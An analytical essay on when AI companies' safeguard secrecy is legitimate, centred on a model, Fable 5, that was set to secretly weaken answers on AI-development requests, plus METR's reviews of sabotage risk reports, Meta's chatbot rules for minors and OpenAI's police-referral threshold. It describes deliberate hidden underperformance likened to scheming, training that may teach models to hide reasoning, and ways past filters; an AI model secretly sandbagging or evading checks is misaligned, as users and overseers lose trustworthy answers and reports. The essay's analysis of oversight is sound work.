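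The essay ends with Fable 5's comments on the policy. The model called refusal honest because a refused user can disagree or go elsewhere, and said that silent weakening breaks the assumption that an answer is a best effort. It said a rare, narrow and publicly announced version could still be defended, but raised the concern that the technique would spread to other uses. The model had found articles about the controversy online before it answered, and the essay warns that these probably influenced it. The comments are therefore weak evidence of the model's own preferences, though the arguments are reasonable.

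Elsewhere in the card, Anthropic assesses the risk that a misaligned model, one pursuing aims its developers didn't intend, might undermine research at other AI companies. This is in tension with its hidden safeguard, under which Anthropic had arranged for the model to do deliberately worse work for some of the same companies. The essay compares this to scheming, in which an AI system pretends to help while working against its user. The comparison fairly describes what the user experiences, but it is less fair to Anthropic, which had announced the policy and could reverse it when people objected.

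### After the change

Anthropic warned in June that the visible safeguard would be easier to get around, so the company would have to accept more false positives while it improved the classifiers. In the revised card, it acknowledged that it had prioritized robustness and coverage so that it could launch sooner.

Anthropic kept the visible version after the controversy. In the system card for Fable 5.1, published in September 2026, it describes tests in which requests blocked for AI research went to Claude Opus 5. In a later edition of its developer guide, Anthropic explains that each refusal includes the policy area behind it, and lists Fable 5.1 and several smaller models among the models that work this way.

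The predicted large increase in false positives seems to have been temporary, if it happened. On a help page, Anthropic lists frontier LLM development among the categories with its lowest false-positive rates as of September 2026. It doesn't give the rates there and never published one for the hidden version, so we can't tell how much, if at all, making the safeguard visible increased false positives. But the claim suggests that Anthropic could make a visible safeguard fairly precise within about three months.

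According to the same help page, Anthropic also discourages probing by charging for requests in this category even if it blocks them before the model has written anything. It does this "to disrupt coordinated attacks on our safeguards". At Fable 5's launch price of $10 per million tokens (the word fragments that models process), 100,000 probes of 2,000 tokens each would cost $2,000. That won't deter a government, but each probe also leaves a record that Anthropic can study. Innocent users pay for their blocked requests too, but they can see the charge and complain about it.

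### Shallow and deep secrets

In a 2010 article about government secrecy, the legal scholar David Pozen distinguished deep secrets from shallow ones. A secret is deep when a small group of officials conceals even the fact that it is concealing something. It is shallow when the public knows the government is withholding particular information. Most secrets fall between the two, depending on how many people know the secret exists, what kinds of people they are, how much they know, and how soon they find out.

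The scheme to give small firms a weaker model was a deep secret, because nobody outside the company had reason to suspect it. By Pozen's measures, Anthropic's safeguard was a much shallower secret. On launch day, anyone could read what kind of request would trigger it, how Anthropic might weaken the answer, and roughly how often Anthropic expected to do so.

But few customers read a 319-page document. To someone who had read only the launch post, the safeguard was close to a deep secret, and the promise to announce every switch made them less likely to wonder whether such a safeguard existed. Most AI researchers learned of it from news coverage within a day, but that coverage probably never reached many of the people who use Claude through another company's app.

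Researchers knew about the safeguard because the policy was public, so they could object to it, and they got it changed in about a day and a half. If the safeguard had been a deep secret, the weakened answers might have continued for years.

The researchers could not protect themselves, because Anthropic had disclosed the policy but hidden which answers it affected. An engineer who had read page 13 knew that Anthropic was weakening some answers, but she didn't know whether it had weakened the one on her screen. Disclosing the policy let people argue about it, but they couldn't decide whether to rely on a particular answer without knowing whether it had been weakened.

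### Withholding help and pretending to give it

Suppose the engineer asks why her training run keeps crashing on 500 chips. Fable 5 at full strength would find the faulty component. Anthropic could respond to her in several ways:

| Treatment | What she receives | What she can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| **Refusal** | No answer | She must ask elsewhere |
| **Visible switch** | An answer from Opus 4.8, with a notice | A stronger model might do better |
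| **General warning** | An answer that may be weakened, with a warning shown to everyone who asks about training models | She should check it |
| **Hidden weakening** | Three plausible causes, without the real one | Fable 5 did its best, and the fault must be one of the three |

All four treatments may withhold help, but only hidden weakening also misleads her, so she may spend a week replacing parts that work. Similarly, an assistant who declines to work for their employer's rival has done nothing wrong, but one who accepts the job and secretly does it badly has deceived the rival.

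Customers paid full price for Fable 5, and the launch post encouraged them to think they would hear about any reduction in the quality of its answers. They therefore had grounds to object to a hidden reduction, even if Anthropic never promised its best effort on each answer and language models often give poor ones. The system card did correct the impression left by the launch post, but customers were unlikely to look there.

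With the general warning, Anthropic could have kept particular instances secret without misleading anyone who read it. An attacker who saw the same warning on every answer would not learn which wording had triggered the safeguard. If 2% of all requests concerned training models and Anthropic weakened its answers to 0.03%, a user who saw the warning would know that about one such answer in 67 had been weakened. The warning would still make users doubt the other 66, so a visible switch may be better for nearly everyone. thezvi suggests other open methods, such as closing accounts or admitting only approved users.

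Some critics feared something worse than weakened answers. The essay mentions that a model might insert a subtle bug into someone's code. Anthropic had announced only that it would limit the model's effectiveness, and nobody has shown that Fable 5 inserted errors on purpose. But a user who receives a faulty program can't easily tell whether the model missed a bug or inserted it deliberately. Hiding the limits therefore made it hard to prove that Anthropic wasn't also having the model insert bugs.

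### Which parts were operational secrecy

Anthropic kept several things from its users, and the security argument covers only some of them. For each one, we can imagine telling only attackers, and then telling only the affected users.

| What Anthropic kept back | Could attackers use it? | Could users reasonably object to not being told? |
|---|---|---|
| How the system detected requests, and the exact changes it made to the model | Yes | No, if they knew the rule and saw when it applied |
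| Whether it had weakened a particular answer | Yes | Yes, because they relied on the answer |
| Any mention of the safeguard in the launch post | No, because it was in the card | Yes |
| What share of the flagged requests were innocent | Very little | Yes |

Keeping the detection method confidential was ordinary operational secrecy, and Anthropic could continue to do so after the reversal without giving anyone much reason to object.

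Hiding the individual instances is the difficult case because, as with the language filter in the earlier example, telling users and not telling them both do harm. Anthropic was right that notices help attackers, but innocent users also had good grounds to object. There may have been many of them, since even an accurate filter flags many innocent people when its targets are rare. Anthropic's security reason doesn't show that these users should have accepted being misled.

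Leaving the safeguard out of the launch post had no security value, because any attacker could read about it in the card. The omission may have been an honest misjudgement. thezvi thinks Anthropic didn't realise how much people would care, and a company determined to conceal a safeguard would be unlikely to describe it in a document that researchers and journalists read on the first day. The missing error rate is harder to excuse, because security was no reason to withhold it and "very few false positives" gives users nothing to compare with their own experience.

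It is debatable whether a greater danger, such as a pathogen that only a hidden safeguard could stop, would have justified the hidden version. Anthropic said it didn't know how severe the risk it was guarding against was, and people would be harmed only if other developers built dangerous systems and then failed to control them. In June 2026, Anthropic decided in less than two days that it could manage with a visible switch.

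## Checking a confidential safeguard without publishing it

Anthropic still doesn't disclose how the visible version of Fable 5's safeguard recognises a request for help with building AI models. A student whose coursework it blocks can report her case, but she can't find out whether the classifier blocks coursework far more often than necessary. Someone with access to the settings and records has to check for her, and she needs a reason to trust the answer. Courts and governments have long dealt with this problem in classified files and, more recently, credit scores. AI companies have less experience of it, though since 2025 Anthropic has let outsiders read safety reports that it publishes only in part.

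### Reasons that can't justify a secret

Some rules limit why officials may keep a secret. In the United States, presidents set the rules for classifying national security information by executive order. Ronald Reagan's 1982 order forbade officials to classify information to conceal violations of law, inefficiency or administrative error, to prevent embarrassment, or to restrain competition. Section 1.7 of Barack Obama's *Executive Order 13526* (2009) keeps this prohibition and also forbids keeping information classified for those reasons. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press describes Obama's order as the current one in *Exemption 1*, its guide to withholding classified documents.

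The words "in order to" make the rule easy to satisfy. An official may classify a report on illegal phone taps to protect an informant, even though this also hides a crime. If her real motive is to spare her agency a scandal, she is unlikely to record it. The Freedom of Information Act provides a partial check, because an agency may withhold a document as classified only if it is "in fact properly classified". A judge can read the disputed document in private and disagree with the official, although judges usually defer to agencies on national security.

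The Act also treats investigative methods differently from rules. Its exemption 7(E) lets law enforcement agencies withhold techniques, as well as guidelines that could help people get around the law. But agencies must disclose the policies and legal interpretations they have adopted, and the staff instructions that affect the public. Judges call a breach of this duty "secret law". In 1975, in *NLRB v. Sears*, the Supreme Court made the National Labor Relations Board release memos explaining why its lawyers had decided not to bring certain cases, because those memos were in effect the law the agency applied. A tax office can therefore withhold the formula it uses to select returns for audit, but not its view of which expenses people may deduct.

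This resembles the distinction between a parameter and a policy. The Act doesn't cover private companies, but an AI company could adopt both rules for its own staff. An employee told to mark a filter's error rate confidential because it looked bad could then cite the rule and refuse.

### What a refused customer may learn

An Austrian mobile phone company turned down a customer because an automated assessment by the firm Dun & Bradstreet Austria rated the customer's credit standing too low. The customer asked how the assessment worked. According to datenschutz notizen's *ECJ judgement on credit scoring*, the firm wanted to withhold the calculation logic and its exact data sources, and Austrian law generally denied people access to information if disclosing it would endanger a business or trade secret.

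The EU's Court of Justice ruled in February 2025 that the customer was entitled to an explanation clear enough to understand and challenge the decision, according to its press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025). Lawyers Week's *CJEU C-203/22 Dun & Bradstreet Austria* reports that EU law doesn't let a country automatically deny access whenever a trade secret is at stake. The firm had to explain the procedure and principles it had applied to the customer's data, but it didn't have to hand over its algorithm, and most people would learn little from a formula. If a firm believes that even this explanation would expose a trade secret, it must show the disputed information to a regulator or a court, which weighs the firm's interests against the customer's and decides how much the customer gets. Data Protection Hub's *CJEU, judgment of 27 February 2025, C-203/22, Dun & Bradstreet Austria*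 describes this as a closed procedure.

A judge in such a procedure can do more than an invited reviewer, because she can order the firm to disclose. But she sees only the cases people bring, and people don't challenge decisions they never heard of, as the lawsuit over the Dutch fraud system showed. The right also applies only to fully automated decisions with legal or similarly serious effects. Blocking a question about protein wouldn't qualify, but suspending an account that a small business depends on might.

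Explanations are also riskier for an AI safeguard than for a credit score. Someone who applies for phone contracts has one identity and makes few applications, but an attacker could open a hundred accounts and trigger the filter from each. If each explanation told him which change to his request would have reversed the decision, he could reconstruct much of what the company is hiding. A company can therefore safely tell users which rule it applied, but it may have to show the detailed reasons for a particular score to someone other than the user.

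### Redactions with stated reasons

California's SB 53 requires large developers of advanced AI models to publish their safety frameworks and summaries of their risk assessments. It became law on 29 September 2025, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025). The law firm ZwillGen explains that developers may redact these documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe the nature of each redaction and the reason for it, as far as the need for secrecy allows, and keep the redacted text for five years.

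Martinez, who writes about the law's effect on trade secrets, points out that developers may redact only the documents they publish. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovery, or within 24 hours if someone faces imminent death or serious injury. State officials may pass these reports to legislators, the governor and other agencies, but must first consider the risks to trade secrets and security (Goodwin, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk*, 2025).

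The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, makes a similar division. Signatories that develop the most capable models publish summaries of their safety reports where this is needed to assess or reduce serious risks. They may leave out anything that would weaken a safeguard or reveal sensitive commercial information. The EU's AI Office gets the full reports, except for anything national security law requires the developer to remove.

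When a company states its reason for redacting a passage, somebody can later prove that reason false. If the company marks the passage "public safety" and it turns out to contain only an embarrassing error rate, the company has misled people in writing. Until the passage is disclosed, readers have to trust the label. Both sets of rules also accept commercial secrecy as a reason, so a lawful redaction may have nothing to do with attackers.

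In the July 2026 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, Anthropic goes further by promising to disclose every redaction in its public risk reports. It aims to justify each one briefly, but warns that many justifications will be very general. It also shares the unredacted reports with at least 200 employees, who could object if the public version were misleading.

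The policy requires outside review of a report only if it covers a "highly capable" model and is "significantly redacted". A model is highly capable if it could replace all of Anthropic's researchers at competitive cost or has helped to double the pace of AI progress. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* calls this a very high bar. A report is significantly redacted if readers of the public version cannot judge whether they agree with its conclusions. Anthropic's leaders, its board or its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to hold the company to its mission, make that judgement. Anthropic could therefore heavily redact a report on a less capable model without having to get outside review, unless the trust asked for it.

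### What METR saw

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports and seen material that the public has not. The reviews cover the risk that a model might sabotage its developer's work or automate research, not filters that block customers' questions, but they still show how much an outsider can learn by reading the secret parts.

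| METR's review | What it saw beyond the public version | Its view of the redactions | Its view of Anthropic's conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| **October 2025:** sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | The full report, an internal critique, sample test data, and written and spoken answers | Justified on balance | Agreed that the risk was very low |
| **March 2026:** sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 | Five redacted passages, a draft internal critique, and answers to more than two dozen questions | All five defensible, but part of one could be public | Agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible |
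| **May 2026:** automated research by Opus 4.6 or weaker models | Further unpublished material | No specific redactions to assess | Agreed, but found the report's evidence inadequate |

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) confirmed that Anthropic had marked each redaction where it occurred, so readers could be confident that the rest of the text was complete. The redacted passages covered topics such as how Anthropic filters training data and how its models differ between generations. METR accepted both of Anthropic's reasons for the redactions, misuse and commercial sensitivity. It thought that publishing the passages would have added little to transparency or safety, or even done harm.

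METR's questions were as useful as its access. It had asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions, including that training had not penalised the model for reasoning in writing about misbehaviour. Such penalties can teach a model to hide its reasoning. Anthropic first replied that any such pressure from training had been negligible. When METR asked for details, the company investigated, found that this might be wrong and revised parts of its report. A reader with the same unredacted text but no right to ask questions would probably have missed the problem.

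METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) assesses the reasons Anthropic gave for redacting five passages. Anthropic had labelled four of them "intellectual property protection", but METR found that one of the four was commercially sensitive and contained no intellectual property. The fifth was labelled "public safety reasons", to which METR would have added "operational security". These corrections are small, but making them required access to the redacted text.

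In May, METR (2026) agreed that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, but said it would probably have disagreed based on the original report's evidence alone. That evidence included a staff survey in which Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR relied instead on its own tests and on the absence of public reports that the model had automated any important field.

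### What METR could not check

In 2025, METR asked to interview Anthropic employees who had not seen the company's answers to METR's list of assumptions. Anthropic invited volunteers and let METR contact other staff privately, but METR had managed only one interview by the time it published. It noticed no substantial inconsistencies, but it could not directly verify Anthropic's estimate of how much more computing power had gone into Opus 4 than into an earlier model. That estimate was one of the few redacted details that mattered to METR's own assessment, so the public had to trust METR about something METR had itself taken on trust from Anthropic.

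Readers can easily miss such limits. *Summary and Comments on Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk*, a post on the forum LessWrong, credits METR with verifying the claims that rested on redacted evidence, which is more than METR itself claims to have done.

The March review contains several objections that METR dropped or softened after private correspondence. For example, METR had wanted to know why Opus 4.6 refused fewer safety research tasks than earlier models. It withdrew the objection after Anthropic explained the cause, but the public still doesn't know the explanation. METR said it had not judged whether Anthropic should have included each such piece of information in the report.

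METR had to accept limits on what it could publish in order to get access. Anthropic could read the March review before publication, remove confidential information and veto the whole document. METR reports that it reworded one minor point, which didn't affect its main conclusions, and that it wants future agreements to drop the general veto. When METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5, OpenAI had a similar right to review the text. Sato, who works at METR, listed what was missing from the published version and called the arrangement reasonable for a document "not intended as a robust formal oversight artifact". That description fits all these reviews. METR had no power to enter the company, compel an answer or order a change.

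### When the report itself is incomplete

A reviewer who reads a full report can judge the company's redactions, but not what the company left out of the report entirely. When Anthropic published its first risk report in February 2026, its filters against biological weapons had been off since May 2025 on the platforms where outside contractors rate and test its models. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that roughly 50,000 people had generated about 133 million exchanges there by April. The February report did not treat these platforms as a source of risk, so no one could have discovered the gap by reading its redacted passages.

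Anthropic disclosed the gap itself in August. It had used a Claude model to search the contractors' messages for harmful biology, and the model marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk. All but 62 came from the company's own teams or from deliberate red-teaming. Staff read those 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. But Anthropic also wrote that discovering the gap made it more likely that there were similar problems it didn't know about, and it raised its estimate of the risk in February from very low to low.

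To catch such things, a reviewer has to examine the system as well as the report. Suppose a company secretly weakens a share *s* of its answers and lets a reviewer draw *n* records at random. Her chance of drawing at least one weakened answer is

1 − (1 − *s*)<sup>*n*</sup>

With 300 records, she has a 95% chance of finding a practice that affects 1% of answers. Her chance falls to about 9% if the practice affects 0.03% of answers, the share Anthropic estimated for Fable 5's hidden safeguard, and she would need about 10,000 records to raise it to 95%. If she knew that the company weakened only answers about training AI models, and answers on that subject made up 2% of the total, she could reach 95% with about 200 records on that subject. A published policy therefore helps reviewers too, by showing them where to look. She would still have to recognise the weakened answers.

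The records also have to exist. On the contractors' platforms, the setting that turned off the filters also turned off the logging of flagged messages. A reviewer who sampled the filter's log would have found nothing wrong, and only the raw transcripts showed what had happened.

Anthropic has also tried using an AI reviewer. It gave Claude Mythos 5 access to internal messages, documents and code, and asked it whether a draft of the August report left out or redacted too much. After 24 minutes, the model called the section it reviewed candid and largely faithful, but said that part of it was more reassuring than the full record supported. It also objected that Anthropic had redacted an entire incident that was among the most informative about the model's behaviour, when it could have published a less detailed account. Anthropic published the criticisms and called them fair. An AI reviewer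 can search far more files than METR's staff could, but Anthropic trained this one and chose what it could read. The Next Web noted that the Long-Term Benefit Trust had not used its power to ask for an outside review.

A company can also use cryptography to prove later that it hasn't rewritten a secret. It adds a long random number to a document listing its settings, then runs the document through a hash function, which turns any text into a short code that nobody can practically reverse. It publishes only the code. Without the random number, an attacker could find a threshold by trying every possible value, because there are so few. When the company releases the document, anyone can compute the code again and compare. A match proves that the document is unchanged, but not that the filter ever used those settings or that they were fair.

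### Whether a reviewer can consent for anyone else

Suppose a reviewer sees everything and reports that a company's filter is justified. She can confirm facts, but the nurses whose questions the filter blocks still haven't agreed to it, and she can't consent for them. They didn't choose her, can't hear her full reasons, and can't correct her if she underestimates how much a refusal harms them. If people who bear a harm are owed a justification they could assess, her assessment doesn't replace theirs.

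In its reviews, METR asked four questions about redactions, including whether they struck a reasonable balance between Anthropic's legitimate interests and society's interest in transparency. A small group can lose a great deal even when the balance is reasonable for society as a whole. Anthropic's policy requires reviewers to have relevant expertise, no financial stake in the company and good reasons to be candid. These requirements make reviewers more likely to be right about the facts, but they don't make them representatives of the people affected.

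The best reply is that the reviewer doesn't have to consent for anyone. Someone buying a house can agree to the price on condition that a surveyor finds no serious damp. The buyer decides how much damp is acceptable, and the surveyor checks whether the house has more than that. Nurses could likewise accept a secret threshold on condition that the filter blocks no more than a stated share of overdose questions and that the company uses it only against poisoners. The reviewer would then check whether the company meets those conditions. This also fits Thompson's demand for public debate about what officials may keep secret, since people can debate the conditions without knowing the threshold.

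The reply works well for the threshold, because everyone knows the threshold exists and roughly what it does, but it works badly for a secret nobody has thought of. Speakers of the five languages in the earlier example could hardly have made their acceptance depend on a rule they had never imagined. A reviewer who found the list would have to judge for herself whether the speakers had good grounds to object, and she might be wrong.

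British courts have met this difficulty in terrorism cases. A security-cleared lawyer, called a special advocate, can see secret evidence and argue for the suspect, but generally can't discuss that evidence with him. In *A. and Others v. the United Kingdom* (2009), the European Court of Human Rights held that this procedure was fair only if the suspect knew enough about the allegations to give the advocate effective instructions. An advocate who doesn't know where her client was on a certain night can't tell whether evidence placing him elsewhere is false. Similarly, a reviewer who has never worked on a hospital ward can misread a blocked question about morphine. She could consult nurses without telling them how the filter scores questions. Or the company could appoint a few nurses as reviewers and bind them to secrecy, but then they couldn't explain their decisions to their colleagues either.

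She also needs a way to act on what she finds. In the language case, she could report that the filter treats speakers of some languages worse than others, and that the company's reasons don't justify this, without publishing the list of languages. Attackers would learn that language matters, but not which languages to avoid, and speakers of every language would know to ask whether theirs was affected. Under the terms of METR's March review, Anthropic could have vetoed such a verdict. Its July policy lets reviewers publish anything that isn't confidential, including criticism of how the company treated them. But the company could still leave the filter as it was, unless a regulator or a court had the power to force a change.

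## Criteria for telling the two apart, tested on hard cases

A regulator who can change a company's filter still has to decide whether the company's secrecy is a reason to do so. The six criteria below combine partial tests from the philosophers, courts and engineers discussed so far. Both the combination and the weight given to each criterion are new proposals, so people should judge them by how sensibly they handle actual cases.

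| Criterion | Question | Where it comes from | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Setting or rule** | Does the company hide a setting, or the rule and the burden it puts on people? | Kerckhoffs; the American objection to "secret law" | Evidence |
| **Evasion or objection** | If the secret came out, would attackers get around the policy, or would affected people have good grounds to reject it? | Kant's test with Luban's repair; Dan-Cohen's two rooms | Decisive |
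| **Public version** | Has the company published enough for affected people to judge the policy? | Rawls; Gutmann and Thompson | Decisive against the silence, if the company could safely publish such a version and doesn't |
| **Notice and appeal** | Can a person whom the safeguard treats wrongly find out and complain? | The Dutch fraud ruling; the Austrian credit-score case | Evidence |
| **Visible alternative** | Would an open measure protect people nearly as well? | Scanlon; Skerker | Decisive against the hidden measure, if the answer is yes |
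| **Limits and checks** | Does the secrecy end at some point, and does an outsider check it until then? | Coordinated disclosure of software flaws; METR's reviews | Evidence |

The evasion-or-objection criterion is decisive because it follows from the definition of operational secrecy, and the two-room experiment tests both halves of that definition. The company has no security reason to keep a secret that attackers couldn't use. And if the people affected would have good grounds to reject a policy, they have those grounds even if they don't know about the policy.

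Whether a company could publish a version of its rule, and whether a visible alternative exists, can also settle a case, but only against the company. A company that could publish its rule and error rate without helping attackers, and doesn't, is hiding more than security requires, although the filter itself may be good. A visible alternative counts against the hidden measure itself, because people can reasonably reject that measure if an open one would work nearly as well, as Anthropic's visible switch apparently did for Fable 5. They can't reasonably reject it if every open measure would let dangerous requests through.

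How closely a visible safeguard must match the performance of a hidden one depends on the danger. Most people would accept a visible spam filter that misses 5% more spam than a hidden one, but few would accept the same gap in a filter that catches requests for help with a pathogen, unless the hidden filter did serious harm.

The remaining criteria count only as evidence because each has exceptions. Hiding one setting can conceal a harmful policy, and Skerker thinks a state may sometimes have to hide an entire programme. Police can't notify a suspect while they are watching him. An outside reviewer can confirm the facts about a harmful policy without making it less harmful. Still, if a company hides the rule, tells nobody when it applies and allows no outside review, people have only the company's word to rely on.

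The next table applies the criteria to three invented cases and two real ones.

| | Filter threshold | Unrepaired way past a filter | Failing alert for children | Meta's chatbot rules, 2025 | OpenAI's police threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Setting or rule** | Setting | Weakness in the settings | Burden on children | Rule | Detailed criteria and results; the outline is public |
| **Would attackers evade it?** | Yes | Yes | With the method, yes; with the failure rate, hardly | Hardly | Yes, with the detailed criteria |
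| **Good grounds to object?** | No | No, while a repair is under way | Yes | Yes | Disputed from both sides |
| **Public version** | Yes | Yes | Possible but missing | Possible but missing | Partial |
| **Notice and appeal** | Yes | Doesn't arise | No | No | For bans; no promise for referrals |
| **Visible alternative** | None as good | None as good | Tell parents | Forbid the conduct and publish the rule | For statistics, yes; for a live referral, no |
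| **Limits and checks** | Ends with retraining; needs a check | Ends with the repair | None | None known | First report due in 2027 |
| **Result** | Operational secrecy | Operational secrecy for a time | Only the method deserves secrecy | Fails by objection | Only the criteria and live cases deserve secrecy |

### A threshold and a way past the filter

The company with the secret threshold of 0.80 does well on nearly every criterion. Its weakest point is that nobody outside the company checks the error rate it publishes. If a reviewer sampled the blocked questions and found twice as many innocent ones as the company had reported, the published rate would have misled people, and they would have to judge the filter again. That possibility is a reason to arrange an outside check, but not to publish the threshold.

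An unrepaired weakness is more dangerous to disclose. Suppose a red-teamer shows the company how to disguise questions about pathogens so that they get past the filter. A woman who lives in a large city could complain that the company is exposing her to danger without telling her. But publishing the method would put her in more danger, and she couldn't use the information to protect herself. She can reasonably demand that the company repair the weakness quickly or, if it can't, take the model offline.

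Her complaint gets stronger with time, because secrecy doesn't stop other people from finding the disguise. If the chance that someone finds it is 1% a day, the chance that someone has found it reaches 13% after two weeks, 60% after three months and 84% after six. By then the secret gives her little protection and mainly spares the company complaints about its slow repair. The company is still hiding the same fact, but operational secrecy has become an excuse that depends on her not knowing. One way to prevent this is for the company to set a repair deadline on the day it receives the finding. If it misses the deadline, it has to explain the delay to an outside reviewer.

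### A protection for children that doesn't work

Suppose a company sells an assistant for teenagers and promises to alert parents if a child talks seriously about suicide. Its red-teamers find that in long conversations the alert fails seven times in ten. The company keeps the finding secret, arguing that teenagers who knew about it could avoid the alert.

The worry is reasonable, because a teenager in distress is both the person the alert protects and the person most likely to evade it. But the finding covers both how to avoid the alert and how often it fails, and only the first is much use to a teenager who wants to hide something. Parents need to know how often it fails because they can respond by talking to their child, taking the phone away at night or choosing another product.

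Suppose 1,000 teenagers have such a conversation, and the alert works for 300 of them. In this invented example, parents who trust the alert notice the danger themselves in 10% of the cases it misses, and parents who know that it often fails notice it in 50%. The disclosure also prompts some teenagers to look for ways around the alert, so it then works for only 200.

| | Alert works | Parents notice by themselves | Total |
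|---|---|---|---|
| **Parents trust the alert** | 300 | 70 | 370 |
| **Parents know that it often fails** | 200 | 400 | 600 |

Disclosure makes the alert worse, but parents still find out about 230 more children. Secrecy would protect more children only if the warned parents noticed fewer than about 21% of the missed cases. The woman in the city gains nothing from learning that a pathogen filter has a hole, but these parents were relying on the alert instead of their own attention. A planned repair gives the company a reason to keep the method quiet for a few weeks, but not to let parents go on relying on the alert in the meantime.

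The Los Angeles Times' *ChatGPT’s teen safeguards failed to alert parents during suicide conversations, report finds* (2026) reports that researchers at Common Sense Media, an American media watchdog, posed as teenagers on more than a dozen new ChatGPT accounts. They talked about suicide, self-harm or eating disorders for up to an hour, and the accounts registered as their parents' received only a handful of alerts. OpenAI replied that most of the testing may have taken place before the parental controls were fully active. Even if so, parents have a reason to ask how long activation takes. They can weigh the finding against OpenAI's reply because both are public.

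Companies usually keep internal test results private unless a court intervenes. NYU Tandon's *Meta Largely Fails to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots* reports that the computer scientist Damon McCoy gave expert evidence in a lawsuit by the state of New Mexico against Meta. McCoy cited Meta's internal tests, in which its chatbots broke its content policies up to 67% of the time. That figure is the worst result, not an average, but a parent deciding whether to allow the chatbots would want to know it.

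### Meta's chatbot rules on minors

Those tests measured how often the chatbots broke Meta's rules, but some of the rules were themselves the problem. In August 2025 Reuters obtained an internal document called "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", which told staff and contractors what Meta's chatbots were allowed to say. Global News covered the story in *Meta AI rules let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids, report shows*. The document, which ran to more than 200 pages, allowed chatbots to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual" but prohibited describing children under 13 as sexually desirable. According to the document, Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff had approved it, as had the company's chief ethicist.

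Meta confirmed the document was genuine. It removed the passages about flirting and romantic roleplay with children after Reuters asked about them. A spokesman, Andy Stone, called them "erroneous and inconsistent with our policies" and said such conversations should never have been allowed.

Meta's secrecy about these passages fails nearly every criterion. Meta hid a rule, and parents couldn't tell from outside that the company permitted flirtatious answers. Disclosure would hardly have helped anyone evade a safeguard, because the passages gave permission and restricted nothing. Parents had good grounds to reject them. Meta also had the obvious, visible alternative of forbidding the conversations and saying so.

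Other parts of the document are more like settings, such as the examples showing which requests for sexualised pictures of a celebrity the system should reject and which it should deflect with a harmless picture. Someone who had read these could look for wording that fell between them. Willison (2025), in *Meta’s AI rules have let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids*, found it understandable but frustrating that Meta kept the document confidential, because such documents are among the best descriptions of how these systems should behave. Meta could have published the rules and left out the examples that would help people get around them.

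The US senator Josh Hawley demanded both kinds of material in *Hawley Letter to Meta re AI Chatbots Engaging Romantically with Kids* (2025). He asked for every version of the standards, along with the specifications of Meta's classifiers and a list of known gaps. A legislator investigating the company may need all of it. Parents need the rules, but publishing the list of gaps would help anyone who wanted to exploit them.

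One could object that Meta never argued that the rules would work only if parents didn't know about them. It said the rules were a mistake. If that is true, Meta had no justification for them, but secrecy still did harm, because parents who read a public version would probably have spotted the mistake sooner.

Court filings in the New Mexico case make a simple mistake less plausible. Newsmax's *Meta CEO Zuckerberg OK'd Sex-Talking Bots for Minors* (2026) describes internal messages from 2024 in which safety staff objected to romantic chatbots. One employee wrote that they had "pushed hard for parental controls" and that managers had refused, citing a decision by the chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. Nick Clegg, then head of global policy, warned of an "inevitable societal backlash" against sexualised AI companions. Meta replied that the state had picked documents selectively, and that even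 these showed Zuckerberg wanted explicit chatbots kept from younger users. The filing contained no messages by Zuckerberg. The messages suggest that senior people foresaw the objection, but they don't prove that Meta kept its rules secret to avoid it.

In October 2025, after the disclosure, Mosseri and Wang (2025) announced in *Empowering Parents, Protecting Teens* that parents would be able to turn off their children's chats with AI characters. They also stated publicly that teenagers could talk only to characters that kept to subjects such as education and sport, and not romance. They expected some teenagers to try to get around this rule. They relied on age-estimation software to stop them and didn't need to hide the rule. In January 2026 Meta said it would suspend teenagers' access to the characters worldwide while it built a new version.

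Meta remained less open about the detailed rules. It declined to give Reuters the updated document. Engadget's *Meta has introduced revised guardrails for its AI chatbots* reports that Business Insider later obtained the guidelines contractors were using.

In March 2026 a New Mexico jury found that Meta had concealed what it knew about child sexual exploitation on its platforms, according to The Journal's *New Mexico jury says Meta harms children’s mental health and safety*. The verdict concerned Meta's social media in general. Bloomberg Government's *Meta Says Child Safety Isn’t Guaranteed in New Mexico AG’s Trial* reports that the company argued it had disclosed the risks and deceived nobody. In August a judge ordered Meta to prevent children in the state from having romantic or sexualised exchanges with its chatbots. The order lasts five years, and Meta has said it will appeal, according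 to KSL's *Meta ordered to pay $567M in New Mexico*. New Mexico Department of Justice's *State of New Mexico v. Meta* (2026) adds that Meta must also display warnings about risks to users and report on its compliance twice a year. The order therefore provides a public version of the rules and a check on compliance, both of which Meta's chatbot rules had lacked.

### OpenAI's threshold for alerting the police

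On 10 February 2026 a former ChatGPT user killed eight people and injured 27 in Tumbler Ridge, a town in British Columbia. OpenAI's automated system had flagged the user's account eight months earlier, in June 2025, because of messages about gun violence, and about a dozen employees reviewed it. Some of them recommended telling the police, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI knew. It chose not to call the police* (2026), but the company's leaders overruled them. OpenAI banned the account and did nothing more. The Decoder reports that, according to a spokesperson, the messages had not shown a "credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others".

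OpenAI's general rule for reporting users is public. Gizmodo described an OpenAI post saying that human reviewers could report a user who posed an imminent threat to others. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (April 2026) adds that reviewers assess serious cases with "structured criteria" and consult mental health experts on difficult ones. OpenAI has not published the detailed criteria or the thresholds its automated systems use.

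OpenAI has a real security reason for this. O'Leary (2026), its head of global policy, wrote to Canada's AI minister that the company had made its criteria more flexible because a user who plans violence may not mention the target, means and timing. Anyone who knew that OpenAI waited for those details could leave them out. OpenAI could safely reveal this much once it no longer required them, just as a developer can describe a weakness after fixing it.

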